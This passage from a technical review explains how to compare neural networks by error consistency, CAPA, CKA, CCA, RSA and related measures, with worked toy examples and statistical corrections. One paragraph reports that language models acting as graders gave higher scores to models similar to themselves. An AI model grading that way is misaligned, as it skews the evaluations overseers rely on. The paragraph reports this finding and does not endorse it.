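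The intervals are wide. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, they still spanned about 0.2 with 400 images, and were especially wide for networks that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For the 0.90–0.90 pair, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.64 with 1,000 images. With 160 images, the number in some of the experiments by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, the interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.77. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 inputs and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

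They also reanalysed a ranking of 52 image models by error consistency with humans. Every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours, but the main finding, that humans agree more with each other than with the models, still held. On Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten models could have been the second best.

At equal accuracies, κ has a simple interpretation. Imagine that one network copies some of the other's answers and that the rest of its answers are independent of the other's. Then κ is the share it copies. For unequal accuracies, the result becomes

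κ = p_copy · 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − expected agreement),

where p₁ is the accuracy of the network whose answers are copied and p_copy is the share of copied answers. For the 0.95–0.80 pair, a κ of 0.35 could mean that the baseline copies 84% of the curriculum network's answers or that the curriculum network copies 25% of the baseline's. Neither number is 35%, which is another reason to match the runs before computing κ.

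κ is useless if either network makes no errors. Klein and colleagues prove that if exactly one network makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other one does. If neither makes any errors, κ is undefined. In the toy task with shape as the correct answer, the colour and shape networks therefore have an undefined κ on the training images and a κ of 0 on any test that includes conflict images.

The paper's significance test uses κ = 0 as its null hypothesis. This is the wrong null hypothesis for testing a curriculum, because two networks trained on the same task will nearly always agree more than chance. Resampling the images doesn't measure variation between runs, so the comparison with baseline seeds still needs several curriculum runs and several baseline runs.

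Language models that sample their answers add another source of noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labeled each problem's difficulty using 32 sampled answers, then measured the similarity of the resulting sets of problems as their intersection divided by their union. The similarity was 0.798 between two evaluations of the same checkpoint and 0.751 between independently trained seeds. Evaluating one checkpoint twice therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing different seeds.

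### Images that every network gets right or wrong

In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, usually changing one thing at a time. The variants had a κ of about 0.7 with the original network whether the seed, data order, optimizer or architecture had changed. So on this test set, κ could hardly distinguish a new architecture from a new seed.

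The researchers attribute this to differences in difficulty among the images. All 13 of their networks classified the same 48.2% of the test images correctly, and all 13 misclassified another 14.3%. The formula for expected agreement ignores these differences, so it counts the overlap they cause as similarity between the networks.

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every network gets the same 50% of the images right and the same 10% wrong, and on the remaining 40% each network is right half the time, independently of the others. Each has an accuracy of 0.70, and two of them agree on 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.80 of the images. Expected agreement is 0.58, so κ is 0.52, even though the networks' results are independent on the only images where they could differ.

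When Meding and colleagues removed the images that nearly all of a varied group of models got right, and those that nearly all got wrong, κ fell close to zero for many pairs. A curriculum study could also remove such images, but it should choose them using runs that aren't part of the comparison. If a researcher removed every image on which the two compared networks agreed, κ would be negative regardless of what they had learned. The study should also recalculate κ for the baseline seeds on the reduced set, since their agreement may fall just as much.

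### Agreement between probabilities

Error consistency discards much of what a network outputs. If one network labels a cat as a dog and another labels it as a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. If two networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, κ counts this as disagreement, although their outputs are nearly identical.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure for multiple-choice questions that avoids both problems. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It keeps the formula for κ but redefines its two ingredients:

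observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(k − 1).

The sum runs over the answer options o, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o. Observed agreement is therefore the chance that the models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer. In the second formula, p̄ is a model's average probability for the correct option and k is the number of options, so chance agreement on a wrong answer is lower when there are more options.

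Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options each. One model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.4. Both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so their error consistency is 1.00. For CAPA, observed agreement is 0.61 and expected agreement is 0.505, which gives a score of 0.21.

But part of that drop comes from the models' uncertainty rather than any difference between them. By the same formula, the first model has a CAPA of only 0.49 with itself, and the second has 0.09. A run that becomes more confident with further training can therefore gain in CAPA without changing any of its answers. Comparisons of runs by CAPA should be at matched loss and include each checkpoint's score with itself.

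Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. If the same is true during training, two late checkpoints will agree more than two early ones, regardless of their mechanisms. The researchers' preliminary analysis also suggests that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

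CAPA measures something beyond accuracy. When nine language models graded the answers of other models, they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the graded models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

### The same errors from different computations

Two networks can agree on every input and still compute their outputs differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always return the same result. They consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. The conjunction and veto networks, for example, would make the same errors on any set of images.

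In their experiments on image classifiers, the highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. CORnet-S, a recurrent network that passes activations through some layers repeatedly, had a κ of 0.711 with the ordinary ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture. The researchers infer that all these networks use fairly similar strategies.

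*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* suggests that shared biases in the final decision may explain some of this agreement. The standard CNNs that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested on line drawings classified only 14% to 38% of them correctly. If two such networks answer "bird" for almost every drawing, both will be right on the birds and wrong on nearly everything else, so κ will be high even if they process the drawings very differently. Computing κ separately for each true class would expose this, because the shared bias produces no agreement beyond chance among images with the same correct answer.

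## How CKA and related measures compare representations

Two networks can make the same errors and still work differently inside, so researchers also compare their hidden activations. They run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. Each network's activations form a representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, 1,000 images and a layer of 512 units give a 1,000 by 512 matrix.

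Comparing two such matrices column by column makes little sense. Training doesn't fix the order of the units, so unit 7 in one network may correspond to unit 301 in the other. A unit may also have no counterpart. For example, one network could have a unit for colour and a unit for shape, while another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. Both layers carry the same information, but no unit in one equals a unit in the other. The layers can also have different numbers of units.

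### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing inputs instead of units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced it to compare neural networks. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. Within each network, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows. These dot products form an n × n table, XXᵀ for one network and YYᵀ for the other. Both tables are the same size and list the inputs in the same order, however many units the layers have.

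CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ).

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and the denominator is the product of their norms. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. This version is "linear" because it uses dot products. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a similarity function that falls off with distance, and found similar results in most of their experiments.

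Suppose the toy task has 400 images, 100 for each combination of colour and shape. Let c be a column with 1/20 for each red image and −1/20 for each blue one, and let s be a column with 1/20 for each circle and −1/20 for each square. Both columns have mean zero and length 1, and their dot product is zero. Network X has two units, with activations 3c and s. Network Y has one unit, with activations 3c, so it carries no information about shape.

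XᵀX has the entries 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √82 = 9.055. YᵀY is 9, and YᵀX has the entries 9 and 0. This gives

CKA = 81 / (9.055 × 9) = 0.994.

The tables of pairwise similarities, multiplied by 400 for readability, show why the score is so high:

| What two images share | Similarity in X | Similarity in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 10 | 9 |
| Colour only | 8 | 9 |
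| Shape only | −8 | −9 |
| Neither | −10 | −9 |

Colour dominates both columns, and shape changes the numbers for X by only 1. The colour unit has 9 times the variance of the shape unit, and CKA depends on the squares of these variances, so colour has 81 times as much weight. If X had the activations 3c and 3s, it would carry the same information, but its CKA with Y would fall to 0.707.

A unit's variance doesn't measure its importance to the output. The next layer of network X could give the shape unit a large weight and the colour unit none, and so label every image by shape. Network Y could not do this, even though their CKA is 0.994.

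### CCA and the choice of what to ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with those already found. This gives one correlation for each unit of the narrower layer, and the usual score is their average. CCA gives no extra weight to directions with high variance.

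For networks X and Y, this score is even less informative than CKA. The average is 1 because Y has only one unit and X contains an exact copy of it. If Y had a second unit for the size of the object, with the same variance as the shape unit and no relation to colour or shape, the correlations would be 1 and 0, averaging 0.5, while CKA would still be 81/82 = 0.988.

Linear regression in both directions is more informative about X and the original Y. X's units predict Y's unit perfectly, but Y's unit explains only 90% of the variance in X. Fitting each of X's units separately shows that Y's unit explains all of the variance in the colour unit and none in the shape unit, which accounts for the remaining 10%.

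CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of the activations. A good argument for ignoring such transformations is that the next layer's weights can cancel them. If a layer's activations change from X to XA, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W keeps the network's output the same.

Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against similarity scores that discard the scale of each direction in a representation. First, gradient descent learns faster along directions with high variance, so the scale of a direction affects training. Second, networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar high-variance directions.

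Their other argument is a theorem about layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. If such a layer's activation matrix has rank n, where n is the number of inputs, weighted sums of its columns can produce any list of n numbers. An invertible linear transformation can therefore turn any such layer into any other of the same width, so a score unaffected by such transformations can't distinguish between them. With 500 images and 512 units, the CCA score between two unrelated layers would normally be 1.

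CKA ignores only rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and constant shifts, so it can show a difference between networks that compute the same function. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. With unlimited data, the best solutions all give the same reconstructions but can differ by an invertible linear transformation of the compressed layer. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, none of 500 pairs reached a CKA of 0.99. With weight decay, pairs trained on enough data reliably did.

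Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of directions that account for little of the activations. SVCCA drops the directions with the least variance before computing the correlations, usually keeping 99% of the total variance. PWCCA keeps every direction but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations.

### Procrustes distance, RSA and nearest neighbours

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating and reflecting one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other:

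d = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊ ),

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections and ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. To compare the toy networks, one can add an empty second unit to Y. Then d = √(10 + 9 − 18) = 1, which is exactly the length of the missing shape unit. One way to turn this into a similarity is 1 − d/‖Y‖, which gives 0.67. Uniform scaling of one network changes the distance unless the researcher first gives both matrices the same norm.

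Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares two tables of pairwise relations between inputs. Researchers choose the relation and how to compare the tables. A common version measures the Euclidean distance between inputs' activations and compares the tables with Spearman's rank correlation, so only the order of the distances matters. Klabunde and colleagues note that the choice of relation determines which transformations the score ignores. For example, if the relation is the correlation between two inputs' activations, rotating the activation space can change the score.

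To compute nearest-neighbour overlap, the researcher lists the k nearest inputs to each input in each network, then averages the fraction of inputs that the two lists share. With k = 99, each image's neighbours in network X are the 99 other images with the same colour and shape. In network Y, all 199 other images of that colour are equally close, so choosing 99 of them at random gives an overlap of about 0.50. With k = 199, both lists contain all the other images of the same colour, and the overlap is 1.

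| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear transformation, shifts | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.994 |
| RSA with distances and ranks | As for CKA, plus any change that keeps the order of all distances | 0.89 |
| Procrustes similarity on centred data | Rotation, reflection, shifts | 0.67 |
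| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 99 | Any change that keeps each input's neighbours | 0.50 |

Renumbering the units also leaves all five measures unchanged. Nearest-neighbour overlap gives the lowest score here because shape determines which images of the same colour are closest. In a real network, unimportant details might determine which images are closest, so the overlap could be low even for two networks that treat the important features the same way.

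### High scores for unrelated representations

The 0.994 is an accurate CKA value, and a larger set of images would not change it. Separately, ordinary CKA can be high even for unrelated representations when there are few inputs and many units.

The diagonal of each table causes the inflation. Each input's row has a large dot product with itself, while two random rows with thousands of entries have a relatively small one. Both tables therefore resemble a diagonal matrix with equal diagonal entries. Two such matrices have a cosine close to 1, even though they contain no information about which inputs the networks treat as alike.

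Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation from earlier statistical work for the CKA between two random matrices. If both have p units, it reduces to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

With 1,000 inputs, the score is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.50 for 1,000 units and 0.80 for 4,000 units. A researcher who compared wide layers with a small test set might mistake a score of 0.80 for strong agreement.

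The problem also affects real data. Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same images. They then shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different image. For recordings from MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was the same before and after shuffling, so it had not detected any correspondence between the classifiers and the brain's responses to particular images.

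### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA removes the diagonals. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The debiased numerator is

H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) · **1**ᵀKL**1** ] / ( n(n − 3) ).

The term tr(KL) sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two terms correct for the tables' averages. Debiased CKA is then H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) · H(L, L) ). Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be slightly negative.

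Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over random shufflings of the inputs. Its standard deviation for n inputs is √( 2 / (n(n − 3)) ), which is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000. In the brain experiments, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data. With the images in the right order, it was slightly positive for fMRI recordings but still zero for MEG.

For the toy networks, debiased CKA is still 0.994. The correction removes an error caused by having too few inputs, but it doesn't change how much weight CKA gives to colour.

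### Calibration against shuffled inputs

Shuffling can also correct measures that have no debiased formula. In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a procedure that works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the score with the inputs in the right order.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and recompute the score, for example 200 times.
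3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ, which corresponds to a significance level of 5%.
4. Compute the calibrated score, (score − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

A perfect score stays 1, and a score no higher than the threshold becomes 0. The p-value is the number of scores at least as high as the score for the correct order, including that score itself, divided by 201.

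Width also inflates CKA when the networks share a signal. Gröger and colleagues analyse two random representations with a common signal and a true CKA of ρ². As width grows with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the value of ρ. Calibration helps correct this. In a rough calculation with a true CKA of 0.25, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, ordinary CKA would be about 0.625 and the shuffled scores about 0.5, so the calibrated score would be (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the true value.

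Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to width. For unrelated representations, its expected value is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs.

Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores will be above average. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, recompute the maximum, and calibrate the real maximum against these shuffled maxima.

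Gröger and colleagues used this method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence that the overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

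### Width and effective dimension

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues accepted much of this analysis but questioned the conclusion about CKA. They show that the average CKA over all shufflings depends on the layers' effective dimensions, not directly on their widths. Their measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio,

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

where the λ are the variances along a layer's principal directions. PR equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The average shuffled CKA is

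√( PR(X) · PR(Y) ) / (n − 1).

In the toy example, PR is (9 + 1)² / (81 + 1) = 1.22 for network X and 1 for network Y, so the shuffled average with 400 images is only 0.003. Two layers that each have 1,000 units but a PR of 20 have a shuffled average of 0.02 on 1,000 inputs. If the 1,000 units in each layer were independent and had equal variance, the shuffled average would be about 0.50.

The two papers are consistent on this point. Gröger and colleagues derived their rule about width for independent units with equal variance, where width and effective dimension increase together. Their calibration shuffles the actual activations, so it accounts for effective dimension without calculating it.

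They disagree about calibrating a maximum over layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the threshold for the maximum depends on the layer pair with the highest shuffled average, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.40 and has a threshold of 0.10. A larger model's best pair scores 0.50 and has the same threshold, but another of its pairs scores 0.42 and has a threshold of 0.40. If the threshold for the larger model's maximum is also 0.40, the calibrated maximum is 0.33 for the small model and 0.17 for the larger one. Calibrating only the best pairs would give 0.33 and 0.44, which reverses the order.

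Shi and colleagues found such reversals in real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and maximum CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families tested. They conclude that the overall geometry may still converge.

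Their evidence for this is limited. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, and the trends depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. For the BLOOMZ family at the middle layer, the trend was 0.70 with the preparation used in the original work on the Platonic hypothesis, but −1.00 when they only scaled each input's activations to length 1. For LLaMA-1, the reversal also occurred when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, contrary to their prediction.

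A curriculum run and its baseline have the same architecture and therefore the same widths, but their effective dimensions may differ and may change during training. Ordinary CKA could then rise or fall from one pair of checkpoints to another only because the chance level has changed. Debiased CKA avoids this because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, calibration changed the trends in debiased CKA by at most 0.06.

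### Similarity already present in the inputs

The real similarity score can be well above the shuffled scores because of the images themselves, not because of anything the networks learned. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will usually have similar activations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. The same pairs of images can therefore have similar activations in both networks. Shuffling one network's inputs removes this match, so the shuffled scores are lower.

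In 2022, Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction. They compute a table K₀ of similarities between the raw inputs and use linear regression to remove it from each network's table:

corrected K = K − αK₀,

where α makes the remaining entries as small as possible. The corrected table can have negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products cannot, so they remove these and rescale the rest before computing CKA. The same correction works for RSA without this last step.

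CKA was 0.99 for the first layer of two networks with random weights, but only 0.95 for a pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy of it, although the second pair has much more in common. The correction changed these scores to 0.43 and 0.72, respectively. This demonstration used only 20 images, which may also have inflated the original scores. The correction also helped to separate trained networks from random ones in a larger experiment with the CIFAR-10 test set.

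The correction assumes that input similarity has a linear, additive effect on similarity in the network. It can also remove information that the networks use. Suppose the pixel similarities in the toy task depend only on colour, so that K₀ is proportional to ccᵀ. The correction then removes colour from both networks, leaving X with shape and Y with nothing. This reveals that Y lacks shape information, but it also removes the evidence needed to tell whether the two networks rely equally on colour. It is therefore better to report the score with and without the correction, along with the score for untrained networks on the same inputs.

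### What to report with a score

A similarity score is hard to interpret without the layer, the input set, the number of inputs, the estimator and the null comparison.

It is best to choose the layers before looking at the scores, or else to report the scores for all layers. The report should also include how the researcher prepared the activations, since the choice of preparation reversed the trend for BLOOMZ. For a language model, this includes whether the researcher averaged the activations over all tokens or used only one token.

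The choice of inputs can determine the result. On the toy task's training images, which are all red circles or blue squares, c and s are identical, so a network with only a colour unit and one with only a shape unit have a CKA of 1. CKA falls to 0.64 if 45% of the images are red circles, 45% are blue squares, 5% are red squares and 5% are blue circles. It is 0 if all four kinds are equally common.

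Every pair of checkpoints should be compared on the same inputs, because the number of inputs can affect even nearest-neighbour overlap. With the number of neighbours, k, fixed at 10, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap was much more stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images. For language models that differed only in their seed, it hardly changed even with k fixed.

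The same name can refer to different estimators. "CKA" can mean the ordinary or the debiased version, and published definitions of PWCCA use different weights. Klabunde and colleagues define nearest-neighbour overlap as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of inputs that appear on at least one list. Under that definition, the toy example's score would be about 0.33 instead of 0.50.

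A null comparison with shuffled inputs tests only whether two representations are related at all. To detect an effect of the curriculum, researchers need to compare the scores with those between baseline seeds at the same reference loss, as they do for error consistency.

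## What representational similarity says about mechanism

A researcher can compare the CKA between a curriculum run and its baseline, measured at matched loss, with the CKA between baseline seeds. Inferring a different mechanism from an unusually low score requires different assumptions from inferring the same mechanism from a score as high as those between seeds, so each inference needs its own test.

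### Equal outputs with different geometry

Inferring a different mechanism from a low score assumes that a network can't change the geometry of its representation and still do the same computation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed a network for which this assumption is false. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so an input x produces hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q and make the replacements

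W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹.

The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same output as before for every input, but its hidden activations are now Q times the old ones.

For example, let the hidden layer have one unit for colour and one for shape, and let the representation be whitened, which means that the units have equal variance and no correlation. With Q = diag(1, 3), the colour unit stays the same and the shape unit's activations triple, while the output layer's weights on shape shrink to a third. The CKA between the old and new representations is

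CKA = (1² + 3²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(1² + 9²)) = 10 / (1.414 × 9.055) = 0.78.

CCA would give these representations a score of 1.

CKA can fall further in wider layers. If a layer has p equally strong features and one of them grows without limit, CKA approaches 1/√p, which is 0.29 for 12 features. The conjunction and veto networks from the toy task, which compute their answers differently, also have a CKA of 0.29 if all four kinds of image are equally common and the veto network's shape signal counts as a second hidden unit. The same low score can therefore come from a change of mechanism or from a change in the scale of one feature.

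Braun and colleagues show that hidden activations can differ by more than rescaling while the network still solves the task. A hidden layer can also carry information the task doesn't need, as long as the output layer cancels or ignores it. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still correctly placed the items in a hierarchy of categories.

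In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, an arbitrary Q would change the outputs. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of output-preserving changes can affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Duplication can have the same effect on CKA as Q. Replacing the shape unit with nine copies, each with a ninth of the original output weight, again gives a CKA of 0.78 with the original layer.

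The range of possible geometries grows with the width of the layer. Theiss and colleagues correlate the entries of a ReLU network's table of pairwise similarities with those of any fixed reference table. If the layer is wide enough and no test input is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1, the network can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 and still compute the same function. For 100 inputs, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough.

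These proofs establish that networks with equal outputs can have very different representations. They don't establish how often ordinary training produces such pairs.

### When the task determines the geometry

Many solutions use larger weights than necessary. Suppose the two-unit network has to output colour and shape at their original strengths, so W₁ and W₂ can both be the identity matrix. The sum of all squared weights is 2 + 2 = 4. The change with Q = diag(1, 3) raises it to 10 + 1.11 = 11.11.

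Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same table of pairwise similarities. The hidden layers of these solutions can differ only by rotations and reflections, which CKA ignores. Minimizing the squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights also gives a unique table, but generally a different one unless the inputs are whitened. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific because the training data completely determine their geometry.

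Robustness to noise in the weights leads to the same kind of solution. If every weight in the example receives independent noise of equal variance, the expected extra error is a constant plus a term proportional to the sum of squared weights. Enlarging the shape unit makes that term 2.8 times as large. Robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not have this effect, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

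Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits from small initial weights. After training, they added, duplicated or rescaled units without changing the outputs. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals, though duplicating units had a smaller effect because the noise partly averaged out across the copies.

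A low CKA is much more informative for minimum-norm networks. Suppose a second network has to output colour at its original strength and shape at nine times its original strength. The minimum-norm solution scales shape by 3 in each layer. Its hidden layer is the same as the one Q produced, so its CKA with the first network is also 0.78, but the two networks now compute different functions. A researcher who sees only the 0.78 can't tell this pair from the pair with equal outputs.

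Theiss and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks. Under certain conditions, all minimum-norm networks that compute the same function have the same geometry, whatever their width, and each feature's weight in that geometry reflects how much the feature contributes to the output. Ordinary training may end near a minimum-norm solution, especially with weight decay, as in Shi and colleagues' autoencoders, but it may also end far from one.

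This matters when comparing runs at equal loss, because weight decay acts gradually. A curriculum run that reaches a given loss in half as many steps as the other run has also had half as many steps of weight decay, so its representation may be further from the minimum-norm geometry. The difference in training speed alone could then lower the CKA between them.

### Changing CKA on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tried to change the CKA scores between a trained network's layers while keeping its behaviour the same. They started from a convolutional network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it further with two objectives, one to keep its outputs close to the originals and one to move the CKA scores toward chosen values. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the scores between all pairs of layers, 85.4% when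 they lowered them all, and 85.5% when they made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree.

The experiment changed CKA scores between layers of one network, and networks with nearly equal accuracy can still give different answers on some images. But the way the scores changed also matters when comparing networks. In the network with raised scores, training had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class far from the rest in the last hidden layer. CKA weights large distances so heavily that such a group can dominate the score.

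Davari and colleagues derive the size of this effect. In the simplest case, two representations of n inputs are identical except for one input, which is at a typical distance from the centre in the first and is moved arbitrarily far away in the second. As that distance grows, CKA approaches roughly √PR / n, where PR is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension from the previous section. With 10,000 inputs and a PR of 25, the limit is about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved.

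Moving an entire class in a direction chosen not to cross a linear classifier's boundaries had a similar effect. The classifier labelled the representation with over 90% accuracy both before and after the move, but the CKA between the two versions fell to nearly zero.

They don't conclude that researchers should abandon CKA, since many applications may never involve such shifts. A researcher who finds a low score can check for these shifts by plotting each representation along its main directions and recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs. If the score is then high, a few inputs caused the apparent difference.

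### Learning order can change the score

Lampinen and colleagues found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that networks tend to represent features more strongly if they learn them earlier. A curriculum could therefore unintentionally change a network's representational geometry, and so its CKA with another network, even if both networks end up computing the same function.

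Suppose the baseline learns colour first and ends with variances of 9 for colour and 1 for shape. The curriculum run learns shape first and ends with variances of 1 and 9. In both networks, the output weights compensate for the difference, so the outputs are the same on all images. The CKA between them is

(9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / (√82 × √82) = 18/82 = 0.22.

Because the networks learned the features in different orders, no re-timing can match their whole training runs. But the final networks use the same two features, with the same effect on the output. The low score would reflect the history of training, and someone interested only in the finished networks could easily mistake it for evidence of a different final mechanism.

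Linearly regressing each network's units on the other's helps identify such cases. Here each network's units predict the other's perfectly, which shows that only the scale of the features differs. The reliance tests described earlier provide a second check.

### Similar geometry from different features

The second inference, from a high score to a shared mechanism, also fails, because CKA and RSA compare which inputs a network treats as alike, and different features can group the inputs in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues (2023) showed that networks using different features can have similar geometry. Braun and colleagues cite this work as an example of how correlations among the test stimuli can confound comparisons.

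For example, one network might represent only the outlines in photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, while another represents only the surfaces. Both could place cats near dogs and cars near trucks, because cats and dogs have similar outlines and also similar fur. The pairwise similarities would match well even though the networks share no feature. The toy task's training images have the same problem, so comparisons of representations should include conflict images too.

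CKA also compares only one layer from each network and doesn't measure how later layers use it. Two networks can have identical hidden layers, with one unit for colour and one for shape, while one network's output layer uses only the colour unit and the other's uses only the shape unit. They would disagree on every image whose colour and shape indicate different classes, even though their hidden layers have a CKA of 1 on those images.

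High scores in early layers are especially weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained to memorize random labels and an untrained one. CKA was relatively high in the early layers, yet the filters in the first two layers looked drastically different. Similarities among the images themselves may account for part of the high CKA, so it is especially important to compare early-layer scores with those of untrained networks.

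### Whether hard tasks force networks to align

If a task had only one good solution, all successful networks would share it, and a high similarity score would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism. The contravariance principle is the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this idea into theorems about two networks, A and B, that solve the same task.

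They distinguish two kinds of alignment. Weak alignment means that an affine map, a linear map plus a constant shift, converts one network's layer into the other's without losing information. Strong alignment means that individual units match, apart from their order and scale. Their first theorem assumes exact weak alignment on both sides of a nonlinearity. Under some further conditions, it gives

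share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m / d,

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number of units that any network of that architecture must use in the layer to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 700, then at least 70% of the units have a match.

The argument is easiest to follow for ReLU units. A ReLU unit's effect on the next layer has a kink where the unit switches on. An affine map can stretch or rotate the representation but can't remove the kink. If affine maps relate networks A and B both before and after the nonlinearity, the kinks in both networks must occur at the same inputs, so each unit in A can be matched to the unit in B with the same kink.

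A second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, the earlier layers match too, except for a set of weights that has probability zero when weights are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training doesn't draw weights this way. They also extend the theory to transformers, where individual units match inside the blocks but not in the residual stream, which carries results from one block to the next.

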